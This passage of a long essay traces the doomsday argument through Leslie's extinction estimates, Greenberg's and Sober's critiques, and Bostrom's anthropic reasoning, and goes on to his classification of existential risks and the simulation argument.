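The book's 30 per cent corresponds to a probability of 27 per cent that the total is settled. Neither seems unreasonable for someone who thinks the universe is probably indeterministic, so Leslie's figures are at least consistent with his explanation.

Leslie's figures depend almost entirely on the probability that humanity's total is already settled, and there is no obvious way to measure it. Physicists might find out whether some events happen by chance, but Leslie needed to know whether those events could decide between an early end and a galactic future, which also depends on wars, laboratories and politics. Somebody who thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the total is settled would get an overall risk of about 14 per cent, and nothing in the survey shows whether that person or Leslie is right. The 40 per cent is therefore a second guess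 made on top of the first. The doomsday argument led Leslie to raise his estimate, but how far he raised it depended on his sense of how open the future is.

Leslie later seems to have become more cautious. In *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (2008), he wrote that the argument may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion if the world is non-deterministic. In a later article, *The Risk that Humans Will Soon Be Extinct*, he called the way to apply the underlying principle controversial, but still thought it safe to conclude that humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy "cannot be high". This is a weaker claim than a 40 per cent risk of extinction within five centuries, since people could survive for a very long time without leaving the solar system.

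### Why a higher risk was no reason to give up

According to Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, Leslie held that people can improve their prospects, so the argument is a reason for greater caution, not despair. He rejected the inference that if our birth rank shows we are likely to die out, and nothing can change that rank, it is pointless to do anything about pandemics or bombs.

Suppose that governments get rid of their nuclear weapons and control dangerous laboratories, so that the first estimate falls from 5 per cent to 1. With a likelihood ratio of 12.7, the final estimate falls from 40 per cent to about 11. The argument multiplies the odds, so it magnifies the benefit of making the world safer as well as the danger, and a cut of 4 percentage points in the first estimate becomes a cut of 29 in the final one.

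If the ratio is 1,000, the same cut in the ordinary risk lowers the final estimate only from 98 per cent to 91 per cent. Survival becomes nearly five times as likely but remains improbable.

The effect of safety measures therefore depends on how Leslie got to 40 per cent. If he assumed that a long future would contain only about 13 times as many people as a short one, measures that cut the first estimate to 1 per cent would reduce the risk from 40 to 11 per cent. If he instead gave a 38 per cent probability to the total number of people who will ever live being settled, the same measures would reduce the risk only to about 35 per cent, the average of 91 per cent in the settled case and 1 per cent in the other, weighted by their probabilities. Leslie's explanation to Smith suggests something like the second method. His answer to fatalism still holds, because acting still lowers the risk.

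Even if the total number of humans is already determined, fatalism doesn't follow, because our actions help determine that total. If a government dismantles its weapons and humanity survives as a result, the dismantling helped cause the long future, whether or not earlier events made the dismantling inevitable. A person who doesn't know which future is coming still has reason to act. The larger estimate may give her a stronger motive, although the 5 per cent alone could move her if she agreed with Parfit about how much would be lost.

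### Greenberg's objections

The philosopher Mark Greenberg reviewed Leslie's book in "Apocalypse Not Just Now" (*London Review of Books*, July 1999). Bostrom (2001) replied to several of his objections in *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*. These objections concern the reasoning from birth rank, so even if they all succeed, they don't affect Leslie's survey or his 5 per cent figure.

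Greenberg pointed out that the proportions in a population may not match anybody's own chances. If more old people lived in Florida than in Georgia, a higher proportion of Floridians might die each year even though every individual would be safer in Florida. Similarly, even if only one human in 10,000 lives as early as we do, it does not follow that any of us had a one in 10,000 chance of living this early. Bostrom agreed, and doubted that a person has any well-defined chance of having a particular birth rank. He replied that the argument does not need one, because the self-sampling assumption (SSA) is about how confident a person should be, given what she knows.

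This reply defends the argument against the charge that it depends on an invented lottery. But it doesn't explain why anyone should have that degree of confidence, since people have always known roughly when they live. Greenberg also pressed this point, writing that we are necessarily alive when we consider our place in history, so the argument's pool excludes everyone who is not alive now.

Bostrom answered with a thought experiment about amnesia. You have forgotten your birth rank, and a reliable person tells you that the total number of people who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. You have no reason to think you are any particular one of them, so you should give each rank the same probability. When you later learn that your rank is 60 billion, Bayes's rule makes you much more confident of the smaller total. You now know exactly what someone who never forgot their rank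 would know, so you should both have the same opinion.

This is a good answer if someone can forget her birth rank while still knowing everything relevant to the risk of extinction. That is hard to do, because anyone who knows that people have built hydrogen bombs can tell that she is not among the first billion humans. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom looked for a convincing description of such a state of ignorance and could not find one. He concluded that until somebody supplied one, people who did not share the intuition could reasonably reject the argument. So the reply to Greenberg shows that the argument is coherent, but not that a reader of Leslie's survey must raise her estimate.

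The amnesia example also bears on Leslie's worry about indeterminism. Bostrom suggests that a quantum event with an even chance might decide between the two totals, and he still expects your rank to make you highly confident of the smaller one. If he is right, chance does not weaken the argument, and Leslie had no good reason to stop at 40 per cent. But Bostrom does not say whether the quantum event has already happened. If it has, the total is already settled and Leslie would have agreed with him, because Leslie's doubts were about events still to come.

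Greenberg also objected that a person stands in the same position relative to Doom Soon and Doom Delayed whenever he lives. "Soon" is relative to the speaker, so a Roman and a modern reader would each find doom equally near. Bostrom's remedy was to state the hypotheses as fixed totals of humans who will ever live, such as 200 billion and 200 trillion. This repairs the argument, but the totals alone don't give the risk for the next five centuries, which Leslie wanted. Bostrom notes in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that a conclusion about when humanity will end requires further assumptions about future population and how the dangers will change.

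Bostrom thought Greenberg's last objection was more substantial. Greenberg argued that if your position in history really were random, a larger total number of humans would have made you more likely to exist. This is close to the self-indication assumption (SIA), which would return Leslie's estimate to 5 per cent. Bostrom replied that the group you count yourself as a sample from should not include merely possible people. He added that the amnesia story has no counterpart for SIA, because you can forget when you were born but cannot doubt that you exist.

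Greenberg's objection is the most damaging to the 40 per cent figure because, if it succeeds, it removes the shift completely. Bostrom's reply shows that one can consistently accept SSA and reject SIA, so the argument remains defensible. But the reply doesn't oblige anyone to make that choice, and a reader who preferred SIA could accept all of Leslie's survey and stay at 5 per cent.

### Sober on "Leslie's Wedge"

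Elliott Sober, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin, criticized the argument on different grounds in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* (*Synthese*, 2003). He called it "Leslie's Wedge" because a graph of a population that grows quickly and then suddenly dies out is wedge-shaped. He interpreted Leslie's claim as one about likelihoods, meaning how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence. A hypothesis can have a high likelihood and still be absurd. If you hear noises in the attic, the hypothesis that gremlins are bowling up there makes the noises certain, but hardly anyone would believe it. Sober also observed that the shift Leslie's argument justifies may be tiny. Neither remark refutes the argument, but both are reasons not to derive the 40 per cent figure from it.

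Sober mainly objected to treating one's date of birth as the outcome of a random draw. Leslie had anticipated this objection in the book and answered it with two examples. In the first, Jim and Mike drive equally often in the same city, but Jim has had twenty accidents and Mike none. To judge whether they are equally good drivers, we can imagine drawing balls marked "Jim" and "Mike" from an urn, although nobody has drawn any. In the second, Leslie imagined being hit by an arrow on a small island and asking whether someone had aimed it. Sober replied that the urn represents a chance process in both cases, since drivers have some tendency to crash and archers have some tendency to hit what they aim at, but that nothing has a tendency to assign people to dates in human history.

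Bostrom's answer to Greenberg applies here, since the self-sampling assumption describes a degree of confidence and does not require any such process. Sober would not have been satisfied. His advice was to "just say no" if this confidence is based on the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give equal probabilities to possibilities one cannot choose between.

Sober also thought that Leslie's assumption makes a false prediction. If your place in a group's history is random, then the groups you join earlier should tend to end earlier. We cannot test this with species, but we can with organisations. Sober joined the American Numismatic Association as a child and the American Philosophical Association much later. If the two began at the same time and both still exist, Leslie's assumption implies that the Numismatic Association should disappear first. Sober offered no statistics,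 but he thought it obvious that no such general tendency exists. There would be one only if joining an organisation started a process that later ended it, or if the joining and the ending had a common cause.

The test does not work as Sober describes it, because random sampling does not make this prediction about organisations that both still exist. Suppose two societies are each 100 years old, and someone joined one in its 60th year and the other in its 90th. If a person is equally likely to join in any year of a society's life, the chance of joining in the 60th year is 1 in 200 if the society lasts 200 years and 1 in 400 if it lasts 400. The chances for the 90th year are the same, so both dates favour the shorter life by two to one. Sober expected to find no correlation, which Leslie's assumption also implies. A real test would need the complete histories of organisations that have closed,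 to see whether people's dates of joining were spread evenly over each organisation's life.

Sober raised and then set aside the most troubling point for Leslie's estimate. Gott treated our position as random among the years of human history, while Leslie treated it as random among births. These assumptions give different results because births are not spread evenly over time. For example, humanity might end now or last another 10,000 years at 150 million births a year. Counted in births, the totals are 100 billion and 1.6 trillion, so the likelihood ratio is 16 and a 5 per cent risk of ending now becomes 46 per cent. Counted in years, the totals are 200,000 and 210,000, so the ratio is 1.05 and the 5 per cent risk hardly changes.

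## Bostrom's work on anthropic reasoning (1996 to 2002)

Nick Bostrom began writing about the doomsday argument as a graduate student in London, at about the time Leslie was defending his book. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, the journalist Tom Ough (2025) describes Bostrom as a Swedish teenager who left school to study at home and later took degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, among other subjects. In what little spare time he had, he emailed transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human lives and abilities far beyond their present limits. He joined the Extropians, an online transhumanist community, in the 1990s and helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

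Some of Bostrom's online acquaintances helped with his philosophy. In his doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, Bostrom (2000) thanked the people, by his guess hundreds, who had discussed the subject with him or emailed him comments. Besides philosophers and physicists, he named Hal Finney and Wei Dai, two programmers who later had a part in the origins of Bitcoin, and the economist Robin Hanson, who had written a critique of the doomsday argument in 1998. By the time of the thesis, the argument had attracted enough interest for a one-day conference in London. Sober, one of the two examiners who passed the thesis in July 2000, soon published his own critique of the argument.

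Bostrom was most grateful to Leslie, who had patiently explained his views when Bostrom was new to the field and had convinced him, in about 1997, that he was wrong "on a crucial point", which Bostrom did not name. They continued to disagree on other points. In *Observer-Relative Chances in Anthropic Reasoning?* (1999), Bostrom rejected a thought experiment that Leslie had designed to show that chances can differ paradoxically from one observer to another.

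Bostrom still credited Leslie in his lecture *Problems and paradoxes in anthropic reasoning* (2013), according to its machine-written abstract. He said that Carter had pioneered the study of observation selection effects in the 1970s but had not explained his principles clearly. In that account, the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler then popularised an "anthropic cosmological principle" that people interpreted in many different ways, and the field's reputation declined. Leslie, he said, cleared up much of the confusion. The abstract also says that Leslie introduced the doomsday argument, but Bostrom credited the idea to Carter in a conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*.

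At the start of the thesis, Bostrom called anthropic reasoning "a philosophical gold mine" because it had consequences for science and there was much confusion to sort out. He listed the doomsday argument as one of several applications, alongside the origin of life, quantum physics and traffic planning. He did not say there that he wanted to prevent extinction, so the thesis is not evidence that the doomsday argument gave him that motive.

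### The reply to Korb and Oliver

Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver published five objections to the doomsday argument in *Mind* in 1998. Bostrom replied in the same journal the next year with "The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking", arguing that all five failed.

One observation can be strong evidence if the two hypotheses give it very different probabilities, which is why a single ball was nearly conclusive in the urn example. This answers the objection that your birth rank is a sample of one and therefore too small to tell you much.

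Critics also pointed out that a Stone Age hunter could have used the argument and would have been badly wrong. Bostrom agreed but thought the objection unfair, since a good method can mislead people in exceptional positions. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth of all humans, nine in ten will be right, whatever the total, and the hunter is among the tenth who will be wrong.

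In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom addressed a longer list of objections, including that we know much more about ourselves than our birth ranks. We do, but the extra knowledge matters only if it bears on the question. A scratch on your ball, for example, would be evidence about which urn it came from only if scratched balls were more common in one urn than in the other.

Bostrom defended the argument without believing it. In an annotated list of papers, *The Doomsday Argument*, he says he thinks its conclusion is invalid but considers the argument an important test case for any theory of observation selection effects. He told Carroll that nearly everyone who met the argument was sure something was wrong with it, but the critics all seemed to have different explanations. Many of their objections would also have led to absurd results in other cases.

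### Why cosmologists need a rule like SSA

The simplest way to escape the doomsday argument is to reject the self-sampling assumption (SSA). In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002) argued that without some such principle, scientists could not use observations to test theories in which the universe is so large that every possible observation is made by someone.

Many cosmologists think that the universe is infinite, or at least enormous. Even very improbable things happen somewhere in a universe that big. Black holes emit matter at random, so there is a tiny probability that one of them will emit a human brain in any given state, including that of someone who seems to remember reading 3.1 on an instrument. With enough black holes, every observation a human could make almost certainly occurs somewhere.

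A big enough universe makes it hard to test a theory. Astronomers have measured the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang, at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Suppose a rival theory puts it at 3.1 degrees. Both theories imply that somebody in such a universe observes 2.7. If our evidence is only that somebody observes 2.7, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the measurement does not favour either theory. The same problem would arise for every other measurement in science.

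Bostrom's solution was to describe the evidence more fully. We know that *we* observe 2.7. If the true figure is 2.7, nearly everyone who takes the measurement will get 2.7, but if the true figure is 3.1, only a few deluded or oddly placed observers will. Under SSA, we reason as if we were random observers, so we can treat these proportions as probabilities. Our reading is therefore strong evidence for 2.7.

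Bostrom illustrated the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with beards. God tosses a fair coin and creates three people in separate rooms. On heads, two have black beards and one has a white beard. On tails, one has a black beard and two have white beards. You are one of the three, and you see in a mirror that your beard is black. The probability of this is 2/3 on heads and 1/3 on tails, so the probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Few people would object to this result. Both outcomes of the toss produce three people, and Bostrom noticed that SSA gives strange results only when the hypotheses imply different numbers of observers.

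### Adam, Eve and the deer

In Bostrom's example of such a disagreement, Adam and Eve know they are the first two people. If Eve becomes pregnant, God will expel them from the garden and they will have billions of descendants. If she does not, no one else will ever exist. They want to sleep together without these consequences, and a serpent tells them not to worry.

Suppose the ordinary chance of pregnancy is one half and a pregnancy would lead to 10 billion people in total. A random person has a 1 in 5 billion chance of being one of the first two if Eve conceives, and is certain to be if she does not. Adam and Eve know they are the first two, so by Bayes's rule the probability that she will conceive drops from one half to about 1 in 5 billion.

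In another version, Adam wants venison but does not want to hunt. He and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. By the same reasoning, Adam can be almost certain that a deer will turn up.

Bostrom argued that Adam's apparent magical powers are not real, because SSA gives him no reason to believe that his plan causes the deer to come. But Adam should still confidently expect a deer without knowing anything about the local deer, which is strange in itself. The doomsday argument works in the same way, with all of humanity so far in place of Adam and Eve, and a long future in place of the pregnancy. Bostrom reported that Leslie was willing to accept such results. Bostrom thought that many people would prefer a different theory if they could find one.

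### The presumptuous philosopher

The self-indication assumption (SIA), which treats your existence as evidence that there are many observers, would solve Adam's problem by cancelling the shift and returning the probability of pregnancy to one half. It also cancels the shift in the doomsday argument, which Bostrom told Carroll might be the best reason to accept SIA.

Bostrom rejected the self-indication assumption, which holds that one's own existence favors hypotheses with more observers, because of a thought experiment in which future physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates that the evidence supports equally. The first implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because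 the second theory has a trillion times as many observers and is therefore a trillion times more likely to be true.

The philosopher has applied SIA correctly. If the physicists ignored her and got a result that favoured the first theory by a million to one, she would still think the second theory a million times more likely. The result is even more extreme if one theory makes the universe infinite. As *anthropic reasoning intro notes on bostrom* points out, SIA then gives the infinite universe a probability of one, although cosmologists still regard the question as open.

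Olum defended SIA in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2002 and, according to Bostrom's annotated list, accepted the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in the same journal in 2003. They argued that Olum's defence failed, but that this was no reason to accept the doomsday argument, because a better theory of observation selection effects would allow people to reject both SIA and the doomsday argument. The two had already written a paper together while Ćirković was in Belgrade under NATO bombing.

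The story of the philosopher makes SIA hard to believe, as the story of the deer does for SSA, but it does not refute SIA. The philosopher has taken account of her own existence, which the physicists ignore, and Olum and Bostrom disagree about whether it is evidence. Bostrom did not want to accept the conclusion of either story, so he needed a new rule.

### From observers to observer-moments

Bostrom developed his rule in *Observation Selection Theory*, the tenth chapter of *Anthropic Bias*. He first divided each observer's life into brief stretches called observer-moments. Under his Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, an observer should reason as if their present observer-moment were a random sample from all observer-moments in its reference class.

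Suppose the only person who ever exists spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, with amnesia so severe that he never knows how long he has been awake. At any moment he should think it 2/3 likely that he is in Room 1, since two-thirds of his observer-moments are there. An observer-moment can last five seconds or five minutes, provided they are all the same length.

Bostrom then looked for the simplest case in which SSA causes trouble. A machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. On heads, it creates a person with a black beard in one room and a person with a white beard in another. On tails, it creates only the black-bearded person. Everyone knows the setup. They spend an hour in the dark, then an hour with the lights on in front of a mirror. If each person has one observer-moment an hour, there are four observer-moments on heads and two on tails.

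This case has the same structure as the doomsday argument. The person with the black beard exists however the coin lands, like the humans born so far. The person with the white beard exists only on heads, in the more populous world, like the later generations under Doom Late. If all observer-moments are in the same reference class, then "I can see that my beard is black" is true of one in four observer-moments on heads and one in two on tails. Somebody who sees that his beard is black should therefore lower his probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3. This makes the less populous world more likely, just as the doomsday argument makes Doom Soon more likely.

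If people who have seen a black beard belong to a different reference class from people still in the dark, everyone in the first class sees a black beard whichever way the coin fell. Seeing one therefore produces no shift towards the smaller world, and the probability of heads remains 1/2. Bostrom argued that the division is not arbitrary, because a person wondering about his beard is in a different position from one who has seen it, and the difference matters for guessing how the coin fell.

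The person in the dark can work out that if his beard is black, the probability of tails is 2/3. An obvious objection is that he should, it seems, adopt that figure when the lights come on and his beard is black. Bostrom replied that the person has also lost information. In the dark he knew that his present moment was in the first hour, and this is no longer true of his present moment. The usual rule for updating assumes that you only gain information, so it does not tell him what to believe.

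This is probably the weakest step in the theory. The present moment is always changing, and people do not usually treat this as a reason to abandon a conclusion they reached an hour ago. The step could also cost the black-bearded man money. In the dark, he should be willing to pay 67p for a ticket that pays £1 if the coin fell tails, with a refund if his beard turns out to be white. After seeing his black beard, he should be willing to sell the ticket back for 50p, which loses him 17p however the coin fell.

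Somebody who accepted SIA would not lose the money. In the dark she would assign heads a probability of 2/3, because heads creates twice as many people, and she would lower it to 1/2 when she saw a black beard. But she would have started out believing that a fair coin had probably landed heads, which is what Bostrom found absurd in the philosopher. He claimed only that using different reference classes is permissible, not that he had shown it to be required.

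### The observation equation

Bostrom then wrote a general formula that works with any choice of reference class. A blog post, *Bostrom's observation equation* (2016), sets it out and explains it:

P(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ [ P(w_s) / |O_s ∩ O(w_s)| ], summing over every s that is in both O_h and O_e

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h, e | The hypothesis, and the evidence you have |
| P(h \| e) | How probable you should think h is, given e |
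| s | A possible observer-moment |
| O_e | All possible observer-moments for which e is true |
| O_h | All possible observer-moments for which h is true; if h is about the whole world, such as "the coin fell heads", these are all the observer-moments in worlds where it did |
| w_s | The possible world that contains s |
| P(w_s) | The prior probability of that world |
| O_s | The reference class of s |
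| O(w_s) | All the observer-moments in the world that contains s |
| \|O_s ∩ O(w_s)\| | The number of observer-moments in that world that belong to the reference class of s |
| Σ | Add up the results |
| γ | The same sum taken over everything in O_e, whether or not h is true; dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1 |

You divide the prior probability of each possible world equally among the members of the reference class in that world, then add up the shares of all the observer-moments that have your evidence. The probability of a hypothesis is the fraction of this total that comes from worlds where the hypothesis is true.

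In the coin-tossing machine example, if all observer-moments belong to a single reference class, each of the four on heads has a share of 1/2 ÷ 4 = 1/8, and each of the two on tails has a share of 1/2 ÷ 2 = 1/4. One observer-moment in each world sees a black beard, so γ, the sum of their shares, is 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8, and the probability of heads after seeing a black beard is 1/8 ÷ 3/8 = 1/3. If people who have seen a black beard form a separate class, both shares are 1/2, γ is 1, and the probability of heads is 1/2.

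### Doomsday with a smaller reference class

The same formula applies to the example of 200 billion and 200 trillion humans, with a prior probability of 5 per cent for the smaller total. For simplicity, suppose that each person has one observer-moment and that exactly one observer-moment in each world has your evidence.

If the reference class includes every human, the weights are 0.05 ÷ 200 billion for Doom Soon and 0.95 ÷ 200 trillion for Doom Late, which gives Doom Soon the same 98 per cent probability as before. If it includes only the first 200 billion people, because later people are too different from us, it has 200 billion members under both hypotheses. The weights are then in the ratio of 5 to 95, and the probability of Doom Soon remains 5 per cent.

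There are also possibilities in between. For example, one in a thousand of the later people might be similar enough to us to count.

| Who is in the reference class | Members under Doom Soon | Members under Doom Late | Probability of Doom Soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every human | 200 billion | 200 trillion | 98 per cent |
| The first 200 billion, and one in 1,000 of the rest | 200 billion | About 400 billion | About 10 per cent |
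| Only the first 200 billion | 200 billion | 200 billion | 5 per cent |

In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of the book, Bostrom gave reasons for leaving people in the distant future out of our reference class. They may have very different beliefs and care about very different questions, and their minds may run on something other than unaltered human brains. Including all of them is therefore a strong assumption.

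If the people of the far future were very much like us, even a fairly narrow reference class would include them. Bostrom accepted that the doomsday argument is more persuasive against a future with huge numbers of people like us than against the future a transhumanist would expect, in which our descendants survive in some other form.

### How far the reference class can shrink

If people could choose any reference class they liked, they could avoid almost any unwelcome conclusion, so Bostrom looked for limits. The narrowest possible class contains only observer-moments that you cannot tell apart from your own. Bostrom used the example of the three people with beards to show that this class is too narrow. If people with black beards form their own class, the two on heads each have a share of 1/4 and the one on tails has a share of 1/2. Heads and tails then each total 1/2, so seeing a black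 beard is no longer evidence for heads. In the same way, our measurement of 2.7 degrees would no longer be evidence against the theory that puts the temperature at 3.1.

The reference class must therefore include some observers whose evidence differs from yours, though a class slightly wider than the narrowest is enough for the temperature measurement to count as evidence. The class of all observer-moments leads to Adam and his deer, which is a reason to reject that class unless, like Leslie, you accept the result. Between these limits, Bostrom asked only that people not draw the boundary arbitrarily. He suspected that some choice would always remain, just as reasonable people can start with different prior probabilities.

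Bostrom used the freedom to choose a reference class to test how scientific a piece of anthropic reasoning is. An argument is rigorous if it works with any reference class that a reasonable person might choose. The argument that we are not freak observers produced by a black hole passes easily. So does his explanation of why the other lane of traffic often seems faster, which is that slow lanes contain more drivers at any one time, so you are more likely to be in one. Carter's warning that life on Earth is no evidence that life arises easily elsewhere also does well, if there are enough Earth-like planets.

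The doomsday argument fails the test because it needs a very inclusive reference class. Bostrom concluded that it was "much shakier and hence non-compelling, especially in its more ambitious versions". He thought that it could still persuade people who already accepted such a class, but that nobody was rationally obliged to accept one. In *Papers by Nick Bostrom*, he called the argument "inconclusive - although not for any trivial reason" in a short note on his introductory article about it.

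This verdict was more modest than that of his thesis, where he announced a version of SSA that "does not lead to the Doomsday argument". The observation equation in the book is neutral and gives 98 per cent for anyone who puts every human in the reference class, so Leslie could have used it to defend his own conclusion. Bostrom had no reason to raise his estimate of extinction risk because of his birth rank, so he would have to base any case that the risk was high on the dangers themselves.

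## The writings that set up the field (2001 to 2005)

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued from the dangers themselves, and complained that scholars had written more about the life-habits of the dung fly than about the ways humanity might end. He had presented an earlier version in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a Californian nanotechnology organisation, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the finished paper. Bostrom was then in the philosophy department at Yale, three years before the Oxford institute was founded. He thanked Leslie, Hanson, Olum and Ćirković, among others, for comments, and all four had written about the doomsday argument or anthropic reasoning.

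### Which risks are existential

Bostrom sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and by intensity, meaning how badly each of those people would fare.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of your car | Death |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A risk belongs in the bottom right corner if the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could recover. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would also be endurable for humanity, though not for the cities it hit. The ozone layer is a slightly odd example of an endurable risk, since Leslie had listed its loss among the things that might kill everybody,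 though Bostrom mentions only thinning.

Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the best current subjective estimate, so a risk can rise or fall when people learn something, even if nothing else has changed. He therefore counts the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk, and the first that humans created, because some of the bomb's builders feared it would ignite the atmosphere, although we now know it could not have. Similarly, a good argument from birth ranks could raise existential risk in Bostrom's sense.

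Nick Bostrom thought existential risks needed separate study because people cannot learn to manage them by trial and error, as they did with earthquakes and car accidents. Protection against these risks is also a global public good. It benefits everybody whether or not they pay for it, so markets will supply too little of it. And if future generations count, the harm extends far beyond the people killed. He didn't mention birth ranks among these reasons.

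### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom took his terminology from T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending with a whimper instead of a bang, and from the title of a book on general relativity. Three of his four classes depend on the idea of posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours.

| Class | What happens | Some of Bostrom's examples |
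|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate | Misuse of nanotechnology; nuclear war; an engineered virus; an asteroid |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | Exhausted resources after a collapse; a world government that stops progress for good |
| Shriek | People reach some form of posthumanity, but only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable | One person's uploaded mind takes over; a stable, repressive world regime |
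| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything we value | Competition that eliminates beings who spend resources on anything unproductive; conquest by extraterrestrials |

Superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond our own, appears twice in Bostrom's classification. It causes a bang if someone gives it the wrong goal and it kills everybody, and a shriek if it takes over and builds a posthuman world around the wrong goal. His example of a bang is a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Leslie had worried more about people who wanted machines to replace us, while Bostrom described a disaster that nobody intends.

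Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top and runaway global warming at the bottom. Many of them come from Leslie's survey or overlap with it, and a note refers readers to "the first two chapters of John Leslie's excellent book" for more detail. Bostrom cites the book six times, but only once for the doomsday argument. Other citations concern the world's stock of plutonium, mass extinctions, statesmen's guesses about nuclear war and the ethics of extinction.

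Bostrom also shortened the list, leaving out supernovae, supervolcanoes and falling fertility as too unlikely to wipe out humanity. He reduced Leslie's dangers from philosophy to a few sentences about people who might decide that it is better not to exist. Beard and Torres regret this and argue that the field lost interest in the beliefs of people who might want to end the world, regaining it only in the later 2010s.

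The four classes fit the doomsday argument badly, because the argument is about how many people will live, and a crunch or a shriek need not reduce that number. Suppose humanity gets stuck at a population of a billion, with lives of 80 years, for a million years. That would be an existential disaster on Bostrom's definition, but it would also mean about 12.5 trillion more births. It would therefore be a kind of Doom Late, and the doomsday argument would lower its probability. But if everyone gradually became posthuman and posthumans fell outside our reference class, Bostrom's best outcome would count as Doom Soon. So even someone who accepted the argument in full would not know how much to raise the probability of an existential disaster.

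### Estimating the risk without a track record

In Section 8 of the paper, Bostrom distinguishes a direct method of estimating probability from an indirect one. The direct method is to list the ways things could go wrong, give each a probability, add them up and subtract the total from one. Leslie had been reluctant to add risks because the sum might exceed 100 per cent. That cannot happen if each figure is the chance that a given disaster will be the one that ends our prospects, since only one can.

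The indirect method uses general facts about the world to constrain estimates of existential risk. Bostrom thought there were few such facts, but that they mattered because they do not depend on guesses about future technology. He began with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of extraterrestrial life. Somewhere between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that visibly colonises space, there must be at least one extremely improbable step, which Hanson had named the Great Filter. If that step lies behind us, the absence of visible aliens is no threat, but if it lies ahead, something may destroy nearly every civilisation that reaches our level.

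Bostrom found several candidates for the Great Filter in the past, including the first self-replicating molecules and the change from simple cells to complex ones. These steps took a very long time, but he warned that slowness is weak evidence of difficulty. Breathing oxygen evolved late because organisms first had to spend hundreds of millions of years producing it, and after that the step may have been easy. He concluded that Great Filter arguments "cannot tell us very much" at present, though discovering life that arose independently on another planet would change this. Finding complex life would be especially depressing, because it would mean that evolution had got past many of the candidate steps twice, leaving fewer places for the filter in our past.

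The doomsday argument comes next, in one paragraph under observation selection effects. Bostrom explains that it "purports to show" that we have systematically underestimated the probability of early extinction, and summarises its reasoning about random samples. He calls the argument highly controversial. He says the theory behind it may be sound, but humanity does not meet some of the argument's conditions, so people should not use it to predict our future. This is firmer than his verdict in *Anthropic Bias*, where he called the argument inconclusive.

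He found a different lesson from the same theory more useful. Life on Earth has survived for billions of years, but this does not show that it is resilient or likely to keep surviving. Even if life dies out early on nearly every planet, intelligent observers will still find themselves on one of the exceptions. Carter's mousetrap illustrates the same point. The lesson removes a reason for optimism without estimating the danger, and it does not depend on anyone's birth rank.

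### The simulation argument

The last piece of anthropic reasoning in section 8 was Bostrom's own. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001), he argued that at least one of three propositions must be true: our species is very likely to go extinct before it becomes posthuman, posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history, and we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. The paper was published in a journal in 2003.

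The arithmetic is simple. Let f be the fraction of civilisations like ours that reach the posthuman stage, and N the average number of simulated histories that each of those goes on to run. Every unsimulated history is then matched, on average, by f × N simulated ones. If each history contains about as many people, the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who are simulated is:

fN / (fN + 1)

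If one civilisation in a thousand becomes posthuman (f = 0.001) and each of those runs a million simulations (N = 1,000,000), then fN is 1,000 and 99.9 per cent of people like us are simulated. A posthuman civilisation would have enormous computing power, so N could easily be that large if anybody wanted to run simulations. The simulated fraction stays low only if f is close to zero, because almost no civilisations reach the posthuman stage, or N is close to zero, because almost no posthumans run simulations. Otherwise, nearly everyone with experiences like yours is simulated, and you have no way to tell that you are an exception.

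Extinction is one of the alternatives because extinct civilisations run no simulations. A civilisation stuck in a crunch would not run any either, so f could also stay low without extinction. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom used the broader wording that we are almost certain never to reach the posthuman stage.

The argument leaves open which of the three propositions is true, so it does not show that extinction is likely. But it links them, so evidence against one makes the others more probable. Someone who divided her confidence equally among the three, and then learned that we are not simulated, would raise her confidence in the first from 33 per cent to 50. In the abstract, Bostrom, himself a transhumanist, attacks the "transhumanist dogma" that we have a significant chance of becoming posthumans who run simulations of their ancestors. He says this is false unless we are already in a simulation.

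The simulation argument needs weaker assumptions than the doomsday argument. Leslie had to treat you as a random sample from all humans, including people in the far future whose circumstances you know differ from yours. Bostrom only needs you to give equal probability to being each of the people whose experiences you cannot distinguish from your own, and in *Existential Risks* he calls the parts of the theory he relied on fairly uncontroversial. The two arguments also interfere with each other. If you are simulated, the 100 billion people who seem to have lived before you may never have lived, so you do not know your real place in the order of births.

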